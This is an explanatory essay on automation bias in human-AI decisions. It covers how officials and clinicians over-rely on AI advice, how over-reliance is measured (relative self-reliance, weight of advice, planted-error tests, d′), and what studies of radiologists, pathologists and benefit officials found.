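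The gap also matters in law. Under the EU's AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits are high-risk and require effective human oversight. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets this as requiring a person who can actually override the system, not just one who is present. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027. In the UK, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, a decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". This is hard to establish from outside, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) considers it almost impossible to prove that a person made a given decision. A record of the seven stages can show that the official had the evidence and the power to decide differently, but not that she used them.

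### Five properties that should change exposure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Five narrower properties should affect how exposed an arrangement is.

The first thing to check is whether the person forms an answer before seeing the AI's. A conflict between the two answers prompts a second look, and answering first also weakens anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) compared anchors shown before and after the relevant information in an experiment with 312 participants. On average, estimates moved 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when it came second. The later anchor still influenced estimates, so answering first offers only partial protection, and none when the person and the AI make the same error.

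The effort of checking, compared with that of doing the task, should matter because people weigh effort against benefit. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes someone with an AI prediction as choosing between accepting it, verifying it and doing the task alone. An explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes engaging with the task easier, which may be why many explanations have not helped. Public defenders who use AI to review video evidence face an extreme case. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) points out that verifying the AI's output could mean watching hours of footage, which defeats the purpose of using it.

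For Daniel's claim, the office could make checking easier by linking each statement in the draft to its source page, so that the official could see the physiotherapist's full sentence with one click. But links help only with evidence that the software cited. If it had left out the physiotherapist's evidence altogether, the official would have no link to it.

*AI Mismatches* (2025) observes that people prepare for mistakes when they expect many of them, so rare errors should raise exposure to automation bias. In Aghion and Tirole's formula, the benefit of becoming informed is B × (1 − eα), which shrinks as the proposals improve. Suppose reading a file like Daniel's takes forty minutes and always reveals any mistake. If the software is wrong in one claim in ten, the official must read for six hours and forty minutes, on average, to find an error. If it is wrong in one claim in fifty, she must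 read for more than 33 hours.

Higher exposure does not necessarily mean more harm. If software makes ten errors per hundred claims and officials catch six, four get through. If better software makes two and officials catch none, both get through, so fewer errors reach claimants even though exposure has risen from 40% to 100%. An office should therefore know both the software's error rate and the share of errors its officials miss before it concludes that more accurate software has made things worse.

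Keeping rejected options visible should also help. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues gave each of thirty airline pilots one of three versions of a planning tool. One design led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. In a scenario the researchers chose because the tool's suggestion was bad, it proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms. Several pilots worked out a western alternative, rejected it because of turbulence near the end and returned to the suggested route by default. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

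The pilots who received the suggestion automatically looked at more kinds of route in that scenario than the other two groups, but some of them judged the alternative on a single criterion and never compared the two routes as a whole. A list of discarded options may therefore do little unless people can compare them on the same criteria. Suggestions could also help, because in an easier scenario 40% of the pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose a slower one that used more fuel.

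When AI advises on benefit decisions, the option officials are most likely to overlook may be waiting for more evidence. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with no money at stake, participants withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. An official who sees "refuse" on the screen may likewise forget that she could ask the physiotherapist.

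The effect of having to account for the decision is the hardest of the five to predict. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, explains that people who share a task with an automated system may feel less responsible for it. Having to justify the decision ought to help, but when Mosier and colleagues held some of their pilots accountable, it made no significant difference to performance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In his account, people think more self-critically when they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they do not know, and feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

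Polish clerks, by contrast, feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, which made agreeing with the computer the safer choice. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* warns that psychiatrists may also defer to software because deference seems easier to defend, though it acknowledges that direct evidence from psychiatry is limited. Bani (2026), in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, recommends that pathology software record each time a pathologist overrides it, so that laboratories can learn from disagreements. This sensible precaution could also encourage deference if only overrides require an explanation, because agreeing would then take less work. Accountability should reduce exposure to automation bias when accepting the AI's answer requires as much justification as rejecting it.

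### A prediction for each type

These properties yield a prediction for each type of arrangement. To test the predictions, an office would need to compare arrangements on similar claims containing the same known errors and count how many errors lead to wrong decisions.

In advisory use, officials who record a decision before they see the software's recommendation should follow fewer of its wrong recommendations than officials who see it from the start. The difference should be small on claims that officials tend to get wrong unaided, because a wrong first answer doesn't conflict with the wrong recommendation. The prediction fails if both groups follow wrong recommendations equally often, or if the difference is as large on those claims as on others.

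When an office divides claims between software and officials, the number of wrong decisions should depend more on how it splits the claims than on how carefully officials handle their share. Officials cannot compare options or check evidence in a claim they never see. This prediction would be wrong if giving officials twice as long per claim prevented more wrong decisions than reviewing a random sample of the software's claims at the same cost. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, illustrates the reasoning. When the software flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them, the number of jurisdictions that reached the target fell from 21 to 17 if people reviewed only flagged cases. It fell from 27 to 25 if they also carried out ordinary reviews, which could find errors the software had missed. These results depend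 on the simulation's assumptions, and real reviewers may be less thorough.

Officials who approve drafts form no answer of their own before seeing the software's, see only one option, and need nearly as much effort to check the draft as to do the work themselves. They should therefore let more errors through than officials who read the file and then receive the same conclusions as advice. Their exposure to automation bias should also rise as the software becomes more accurate. Either prediction could fail without the other. Approvers might catch just as many errors as advised officials, or they might catch the same share of errors whether the software is wrong in one claim in fifty or one in ten.

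Exposure to automation bias is harder to predict in integrated co-production because its properties have opposing effects. The official handles the evidence throughout, which should make checking easier, but she has no separate answer of her own, and rejected options scroll out of view as the conversation continues. A more confident prediction is that a mistake introduced early, while she is framing the question or interpreting the evidence, will survive more often than the same mistake introduced in the last exchange, because she will have built more of her own work on it. If she catches early mistakes as often as late ones, this explanation is wrong.

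It is also possible that the type of arrangement adds no risk of its own once the properties are the same. An office could test this by requiring officials to read the file and record their own decision before they open the software's draft. If they then catch as many errors as officials who use the software for advice and also decide first, the risk came from the order of work. The office could then keep the drafts, though it would lose much of the time they save.

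## Measuring over-reliance in an arrangement

To find out whether officials who approve drafts let more errors through than officials who receive advice, the benefit office has to count how often each group accepts wrong output. Asking officials how much they trust the software, or counting how often they agree with it, would be easier but would not measure over-reliance.

### Why trust and agreement are poor substitutes

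Trust questionnaires predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on an AI system followed its advice more often, but their questionnaire scores explained 18% of the variation in how often they followed it (a correlation of 0.425). Even a perfect correlation would not have shown that the questionnaire measures over-reliance, because it would have covered both right and wrong advice.

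Behaviour can also change while trust stays the same. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, people followed correct advice more often, but their trust ratings did not change. Participants with higher trust accepted more of both the correct and the wrong advice, so a manager cannot tell from rising trust alone whether reliance has improved. People may not notice that an AI system is influencing them. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) felt in control of what they wrote with an AI assistant, although its suggestions changed the content and, for some, their own opinion.

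The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses it to measure automation bias. But a high agreement rate, like the low override rate in the Polish job centres, may only mean that the software is usually right. People might also have given most of the same answers without the software.

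### Comparing answers before and after the advice

The basic design records the person's unaided answer, the AI's answer, the person's final answer and the correct answer for each case. Organisations are most likely to lack the unaided answer. If an official wrongly refuses a claim after the software recommends refusal, nobody can know without her unaided answer whether the recommendation changed her decision or she would have refused the claim anyway.

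Schemmer and colleagues define two ratios, using only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right:

Relative AI reliance = wrong answers that the person corrects after right advice ÷ all cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

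Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A low relative AI reliance indicates under-reliance, and a low relative self-reliance indicates over-reliance. One minus relative self-reliance is the rate at which wrong advice overturns a correct answer.

A single combined score can hide which of the two errors has changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by two to four percentage points, but people overrode wrong advice in about 38% of trials with explanations and 40% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI but did not help them spot its mistakes.

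Researchers also use the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It shows how strongly the AI influences people but not whether the person or the AI was right.

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

(final estimate − unaided estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − unaided estimate)

If a loss adjuster would have said £500, sees the software's estimate of £900 and settles on £700, his weight of advice is 0.5. It would be 0 if he ignored the software and 1 if he adopted its figure. The formula is undefined when his initial estimate equals the software's, because it then divides by zero. The result can also be negative, for example if he distrusts the software so much that he lowers his estimate to £400.

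Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's move by that move plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. This ignores the direction of the move, so the adjuster who drops to £400 in protest would score 0.17, as if the software had mildly persuaded him. Neither version accounts for the true value of the damage, so moving all the way to £900 gets the same score whether it is over-reliance (the damage is worth £500) or good judgement (the damage is worth £900).

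### A worked example

Suppose an official answers 200 yes-or-no questions about claims, sees the software's answers, and then gives her final answers.

| Who was right at first | Cases | What she does after seeing the AI's answer | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 148 | Keeps her answer | 148 |
| Only the official | 12 | Keeps 6, drops 6 | 6 |
| Only the AI | 32 | Corrects 24, keeps 8 wrong answers | 24 |
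| Neither | 8 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 200 | | 178 |

Her relative self-reliance is 6 ÷ 12, or 0.50, and her relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 32, or 0.75. Her accuracy rises from 80% to 89%, so the advice helped her, though the AI alone would have scored 90%.

Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for the pair to beat the AI alone, assuming that the person never changes an answer on which the two already agree. Relative self-reliance times the number of cases that only the person got right must exceed (1 − relative AI reliance) times the number that only the AI got right. The official saved six cases from the software's mistakes (0.50 × 12) but lost eight by rejecting its correct advice (0.25 × 32), so the pair got two fewer cases right than the software alone. To beat the software, she would have had to keep nine of her 12 correct answers.

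Her final answers agree with the AI's in 186 cases, or 93%. Two colleagues could start with the same answers, also switch to the AI's answer in 30 of the 44 disagreements, and have the same agreement rate but very different results.

| | Correct answers dropped (of 12) | Wrong answers corrected (of 32) | Agreement with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning colleague | 0 | 30 | 93% | 95% |
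| The official | 6 | 24 | 93% | 89% |
| Misled colleague | 12 | 18 | 93% | 83% |

Final accuracy distinguishes these three people, but someone who copied every answer from the software would score 90% and appear slightly better than the official. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) define a test question's "AI floor" as the success rate of the best such low-effort strategy, and estimate it by running the AI on the question before any person sees it. An office could likewise calculate the score for pure copying before it credits staff with a good result.

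Equal accuracy can also hide different mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared an AI system that recommended answers with one designed around hypotheses, in an experiment with 290 people. Performance was identical, but the recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people considered sufficient, which changed the mix of errors. A benefit office should count wrong refusals and wrong awards separately, because ten of either have the same effect on accuracy but do very different harm.

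The official's relative self-reliance of 0.50 is also uncertain, because it is estimated from only 12 of the 200 test cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.21 to 0.79. More accurate software would leave even fewer cases for the estimate.

### How the same errors produce different rates

In this example, wrong advice overturned six correct answers. Depending on the definition, the official's over-reliance could be anything from 3% to 70%.

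| What the measure counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overturned answers, out of all cases | 6 ÷ 200 | 3% |
| Overturned answers, out of all initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 44 | 14% |
| Overturned answers, out of all cases in which the AI was wrong | 6 ÷ 20 | 30% |
| Overturned answers, out of cases in which only the official was right | 6 ÷ 12 | 50% |
| All wrong AI answers that she ended up giving, out of all cases in which the AI was wrong | 14 ÷ 20 | 70% |

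The 50% counts only the harm done by the advice, so it is the better measure of automation bias. The 70% measures the arrangement's exposure, because it also includes the eight shared errors, which the software did not cause but which she failed to stop. An office that wants to know how many bad decisions will reach claimants needs the 70%.

Published rates are easy to misread for this reason. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts overturned 38 of their own correct assessments, out of 560 assessments in total, including those in which the AI was right. The 7% therefore corresponds to the 3% in the example and does not mean experts resisted wrong advice 93% of the time. The experts had given their unaided answers two weeks earlier, and no group repeated the task without the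 AI, so some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found no agreed way to measure reliance. They excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the wider research is probably even less consistent. Ten studies counted every accepted wrong output as over-reliance, which would give 70% in the example. Another ten followed Schemmer and colleagues and left out shared errors. The remaining two assessed whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed the decision. Accuracy was the most common measure, reported in 16 studies, while nine reported relative self-reliance and eight reported agreement rates.

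Papers sometimes copy the formulas incorrectly. The review's appendix inverts the fraction for weight of advice, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) labels both of Schemmer's ratios "RAIR", the abbreviation for relative AI reliance. If a study publishes the counts behind its percentages, as in the table of 200 cases, readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

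Some experiments use questions that nearly everyone can answer, so that they don't have to ask participants for an unaided answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts automation bias only when someone follows wrong AI advice on an easy item. The statistically adjusted rate was 8.3% for cadets at the US Military Academy and 18.2% for the general public. Most people would presumably have got these items right alone, so they probably would have made few of these errors without the advice. However, the result doesn't measure over-reliance in difficult cases, where people may need advice most.

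A yes-or-no format would also miss the effect reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, that people withhold judgement less often when they have AI advice. One of that study's experiments made "I don't know" a real option by paying ten cents for a right answer, deducting ten cents for a wrong one and leaving pay unchanged for a withheld one. An office could similarly let officials answer "ask for more evidence", and record how often they drop that answer after seeing the software's advice.

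### Which tests suit which type

The before-and-after design suits advisory use best, because the person can answer each case twice. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) used this design to test analyses written by language models. Average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but the design also revealed harm not visible in the average, with a harmful rate of up to 6.6% for one small model.

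If staff normally see the AI's answer first, asking for their own answer beforehand changes the arrangement. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that doing so may reduce over-reliance and anchor people to their first answer. They suspect that anchoring partly explains why their participants corrected only 30% of their wrong answers when the AI gave correct advice without explanations. Researchers can instead collect the unaided answers well in advance, as Rosbach and colleagues did, or give the same cases to a separate group without the AI. Using a separate group shows only how the groups differ on average, not which people changed their answers because of the AI.

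In an approval arrangement, the office can plant errors in the drafts and count how many the approvers catch, since there is usually no unaided answer to record. The planted errors should resemble the mistakes the software makes. For example, a tester could delete "on a good day" from a correct summary of a physiotherapist's letter and leave the letter in the file.

Peh and colleagues use ordinary code to insert such errors after the AI has written its draft. When they told the AI to state a falsehood itself, it refused in all five attempts and sometimes revealed the test by explaining why.

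A planted-error test has to measure how often people reject sound work as well as how often they catch errors, because an approver who rejects everything will catch every error. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing, four of them deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion cited a theory with invented references. Students who did not have to justify their choices accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions and 81% of the sound ones. Those who had to justify each choice in writing accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones.

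Signal detection theory, a set of methods for studying how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two rates into one measure of discernment:

d′ = z(share of flawed items rejected) − z(share of sound items rejected)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people reject sound and flawed items equally often. The students' average rates give a d′ of roughly 0.5 without justifications and 1.3 with them. The students who wrote justifications had become better at telling flawed items from sound ones, not just more likely to reject items.

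Planted errors can also reveal when approval has turned into delegation. If almost every approver signs a draft that plainly contradicts the first page of the file, they are probably not comparing drafts with files at all.

Divided work needs a different test, because no official sees the claims that the software settles. The office can draw a random sample of these claims and have people decide them again. The reviewers should not see the software's decision until they have made their own, or the audit will suffer from the bias it is supposed to detect. Reviewers can still make the same errors as the software, so a second reviewer is worthwhile for difficult claims.

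Even if an audit finds no errors, there may still be many in the cases it didn't check. If a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Peh and colleagues use this rule to decide how often to run an AI on a test question, but it also applies to audits. Suppose the software settles 10,000 claims a month and reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 300. The error rate could still be 1%, or 100 wrong decisions a month. A sample of 59 claims with no errors would only show that the rate is probably below 5%.

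Integrated co-production is the hardest type to measure, because there may be neither an unaided answer nor a correct one. Consider an official and a chatbot writing guidance that could reasonably be strict or lenient. The office can randomly assign the chatbot a preference for one or the other and compare the results:

Influence = share of strict texts when the AI favours strictness − share of strict texts when the AI favours leniency

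If the shares are 60% and 40%, the AI's preference has moved the result by 20 percentage points. Random assignment matters because language models tend to agree with their users. Without it, a chatbot that merely echoed strict officials would appear to have persuaded them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used random assignment for questions that did have correct answers. Its human advisers also had to argue for assigned positions, and in 48% of trials they argued against their own initial answer.

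Researchers can also compare people who use the AI with a group that works without it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some stated a preference, discussed it with a language model or another person, and then decided, while a control group decided without advice. There was no correct amount to give, but a difference between the groups would have shown that the advice influenced people. Neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

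Both methods measure influence, which is over-reliance only if people had reason to resist it. Peh and colleagues add a simpler check on whether people understand what they have produced. Once the work is final, they switch off the AI and ask the person short questions about the work. If an official cannot say why the guidance treats two claimants differently, she probably passed on that decision without making it herself.

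### When the test differs from the job

Planted errors are usually much more common than real ones. Schemmer's AI system was wrong about 14% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was wrong half the time. Half of the suggestions in Tao's study were flawed too. Raising the error rate saves time, but it also changes how people ought to behave.

In signal detection theory, the strength of evidence that a sensible approver needs before objecting is proportional to the ratio of sound to faulty output. The ratio is one to one when half the drafts contain an error and 49 to one when one draft in 50 does. If the consequences of mistakes stay the same, approvers should therefore need evidence 49 times as strong in the second case. Some will also stop looking for errors when they are rare. An approver who catches 60% of errors in a test where they are common may catch far fewer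 at work, where they are not.

Planted-error tests are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting how many errors will get through. The comparison is fair if the groups working under each arrangement face the same errors at the same frequency, although the gap between them could still change when errors are rare. Testing at a more realistic error rate requires a lot of reviewing. An approver would have to review 1,000 drafts to encounter 20 planted errors at a rate of one in 50.

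People may also check more carefully when they know that someone is watching. Tao and colleagues reduced this problem by presenting the task as preparation for a class discussion, without telling students to be critical. An employer could warn staff that some drafts will contain planted errors without revealing which ones. If the warning itself makes people more careful, the results won't reflect how well they checked before the tests began. If the tests use live cases, someone also has to remove every planted error that the approvers miss, or a claimant like Daniel could lose his benefit because of one.

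## When the AI advises and the person decides

A tool that advises a radiologist can show her its answer before she reads the scan, after she has recorded her own reading, or only when she asks for it. These are the AI-first, AI-follow and request-driven patterns that Gomez and colleagues counted. She makes the diagnosis in all three, so a hospital could truthfully call each one "AI-assisted reading".

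Many of the experiments on how experts handle wrong advice use medical images, because researchers can compare each reading with an agreed diagnosis. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites controlled experiments in mammography, chest radiography and pathology, but it found none in which sonographers received deliberately wrong suggestions while scanning.

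### When the AI's answer comes first

The best-known figures come from Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories generally mean greater suspicion of cancer. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

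When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the very experienced 45.5%. This result is still relevant now that AI models are better, because it concerns how people respond to advice they trust, whatever its source.

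However, these figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so they do not mean that wrong advice caused errors in 60% of the inexperienced group's readings. Choosing the exact category is hard. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists chose the same category as an expert panel in only 46.6% of unaided readings. If Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists would have done about as well alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by some 27 percentage points and right advice raised it by 33. This is only a rough estimate because the two studies used different readers and images, but it suggests that much of the 60-point gap came from right advice improving accuracy.

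In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. When they used the tool, they had to look at its marks before the original images. Half of the scans had at least one false alarm, where the tool had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

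Without the tool, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm at these spots in 63.3% of their readings. When they saw the tool's false alarms, they were certain in only 23.3%. The figures for the moderately experienced group were 60.0% without the tool and 46.7% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The three most experienced radiologists were certain in 63.3% of readings both with and without the tool.

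Moving from "certainly not" to "probably not" is not yet a wrong diagnosis, but the added doubt led the least experienced group to recommend a follow-up MRI for 21 of the false alarms instead of nine. The tool also raised the share of real aneurysms this group found from 69% to 100%. A department that took the tool away from its junior radiologists would therefore order fewer needless scans but miss more aneurysms.

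False alarms at least give the radiologist something to examine. Many of Kim's radiologists assumed that the manufacturer had designed the tool to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. An eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews suggests that they should have worried more. Ten readers from the UK's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them.

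According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when they had the AI. This is the kind of omission error Skitka observed when her automated aid failed to flag an event. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may differ in a clinic. But the eye movements make it unlikely that the readers saw the cancers and merely judged them differently.

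An average improvement can also hide harm near a cut-off that determines what happens to a patient. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and their estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. But laboratories also need to know whether the share is above or below 25%, because a common genetic test is unreliable below that level. The experts switched to the AI's side of this line 67 times, and 38 of those switches were mistakes and 29 were corrections.

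### Why the rates differ so much

Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% among pathologists, while inexperienced radiologists in Dratsch's study misrated 80% of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong. The studies measured different things, so the gap does not show that pathologists are far more careful than radiologists.

| Study | Source and frequency of wrong advice | What the researchers counted | Result |
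|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Simulated; 12 of 40 suggestions | Wrong ratings, out of mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 55% to 80%, depending on experience |
| Kim and colleagues | Commercial tool; false alarms in 10 of 20 scans | Drop in "certainly no aneurysm" ratings at false alarms | 0 to 40 percentage points, depending on experience |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Working AI model; large errors on about half of the images | Correct answers overturned, out of all readings with AI | 7% |

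Much of the difference comes from how the researchers counted, since the 7% is a share of all readings, not only those with wrong advice. If the AI had put a quarter of the images on the wrong side of the 25% line, for example, the 38 overturned answers would have been 27% of the readings with wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier medical studies of overturned answers found rates of 6% to 11%. They take this agreement as a sign that automation bias is similar across medical fields, but some of the agreement may come from the studies counting in the same way.

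Other researchers also count errors that the person might have made alone. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulated study of breast imaging with trainee radiologists, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. Its rate therefore includes shared errors, as does the 70% in the example of the official's 200 cases.

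The rate also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If Rosbach's AI had made half as many errors, the 7% would have fallen to about 3.5%, even if the experts had been just as easy to mislead. But rarer errors might also have made the experts less watchful, which would have raised the rate. A low rate across all readings may therefore reflect a good AI, careful people or both.

Simulation lets researchers choose the AI's errors, which they cannot do with a real system. A real system may make most of its mistakes on images that are also hard for people. Its users would get fewer of those images right on their own, so wrong advice would turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but they would also catch fewer of the system's mistakes. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 suggestions is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. He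 concludes that Dratsch's study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but does not estimate how much harm such advice does in routine screening.

The form of the answer also affects the measured rate of automation bias. A pathologist who would have estimated 40% tumour cells but says 60% to match the AI has made no error by Rosbach's count, because both estimates are above 25%. A radiologist who moves by a single BI-RADS category, however, can turn a correct rating into a wrong one. Comparing published rates therefore requires checking how large a change had to be to count as an error.

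### When the person answers first

The most common remedy for automation bias is to make people form a view before they see the AI's answer. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision and makes people think. Clinicians already use others, such as checklists and diagnostic "time-outs". In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied cognitive forcing to AI advice and tested it in an online experiment with 199 participants.

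The participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to detect that ingredient. For example, it might miss the rice on a plate and suggest replacing the broccoli. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

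When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time. Those who first had to answer, click or wait did so 48% of the time. These three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is better evidence for making people pause than for making them answer first.

The forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants chose the right ingredient 49% of the time without any AI, 8% when they saw its suggestion immediately, and 27% with the forcing designs. Across all questions, accuracy was almost the same with immediate advice (56%) as with forcing (57%). These averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right, the under-reliance one would expect if people had become more attached to their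 own answers.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to do worse when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system more. An employer who picks the design staff prefer may therefore pick the one that leaves them most exposed to its errors. The benefit of the forcing designs was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from 2% to 11% on the full task (finding the ingredient and its best replacement), while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much disruption can overload people and worsen their performance.

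A recent medical trial is less encouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording, and half gave their own answer first and could then change it. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but they lowered its accuracy from 90% in the first block of ten recordings to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%.

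Answering first did not help overall, although the researchers had predicted that it would. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks, but with only 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance.

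The unaided accuracy of participants who answered first did not decline significantly across the blocks, so their final accuracy fell because they changed their answers. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so everyone who switched to its answer had noticed the disagreement and given up a correct answer.

This was a sensible response to what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The probability that the AI is right is

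(0.96 × 0.20) ÷ (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) ≈ 0.86

She should therefore give way in about six disagreements out of seven. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50% without her knowledge, the same calculation gives 0.20, and she should keep her own answer in four disagreements out of five. Answering first alerts her to the disagreement, but she also needs to know the system's current accuracy to tell which calculation applies. Few participants worked out the current accuracy for themselves, and only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable.

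Schlicker and colleagues found that participants lost confidence in their own answers faster than they lost trust in the AI. They cautiously suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves instead of the system. The trial is a limited test of ordinary practice. Real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which should have warned participants that something was wrong but may also have confused them.

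The two experiments are compatible if answering first helps mainly when people can settle a disagreement by looking again. Buçinca's participants could look back at the picture and see that the AI had overlooked the rice. Schlicker's participants could replay the recording, but a faint murmur is hard to confirm, and the AI gave them only the word "normal" or "abnormal" and a visualisation of the sound. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. It implies that a benefit office would gain more from making officials answer first if they were directed to a particular page of the file whenever they disagreed with the AI.

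The trainee radiologists in the study by Cîrlig and colleagues also answered first, reading 112 mammography examinations alone. Four weeks later, they saw the AI's output beside their earlier answers and changed the BI-RADS category in only 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%). Of these changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts and 80, more than a third, took them further away.

The trainees changed their confidence more readily than their answers. In 14.6% of readings, they kept the same category but reported a different level of confidence, usually a higher one. For 83% of these changes, they said the reason was that they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. The share of readings in which they were fairly or very confident rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%.

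A measure of over-reliance that compares only the answers would miss this effect. An AI that makes the same mistake as a trainee could make the trainee more sure of the wrong reading, with less reason to ask a colleague. The trainees in this study sometimes deferred to the AI even though it had analysed only two-dimensional images and they had three-dimensional ones as well. The study had no group that read the images a second time without AI, so some of the added confidence may have come from seeing them again.

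### When the person has to ask

With advice on request, people work alone until they want help and can skip the advice on cases they find easy. In Buçinca's experiment, this reduced over-reliance about as much as answering before seeing the advice did. However, participants could click the button for advice without committing to an answer, so someone who clicked it at once would be in much the same position as a person who sees the advice immediately. To tell which arrangement it has in practice, an organisation would need to record how soon people ask for advice.

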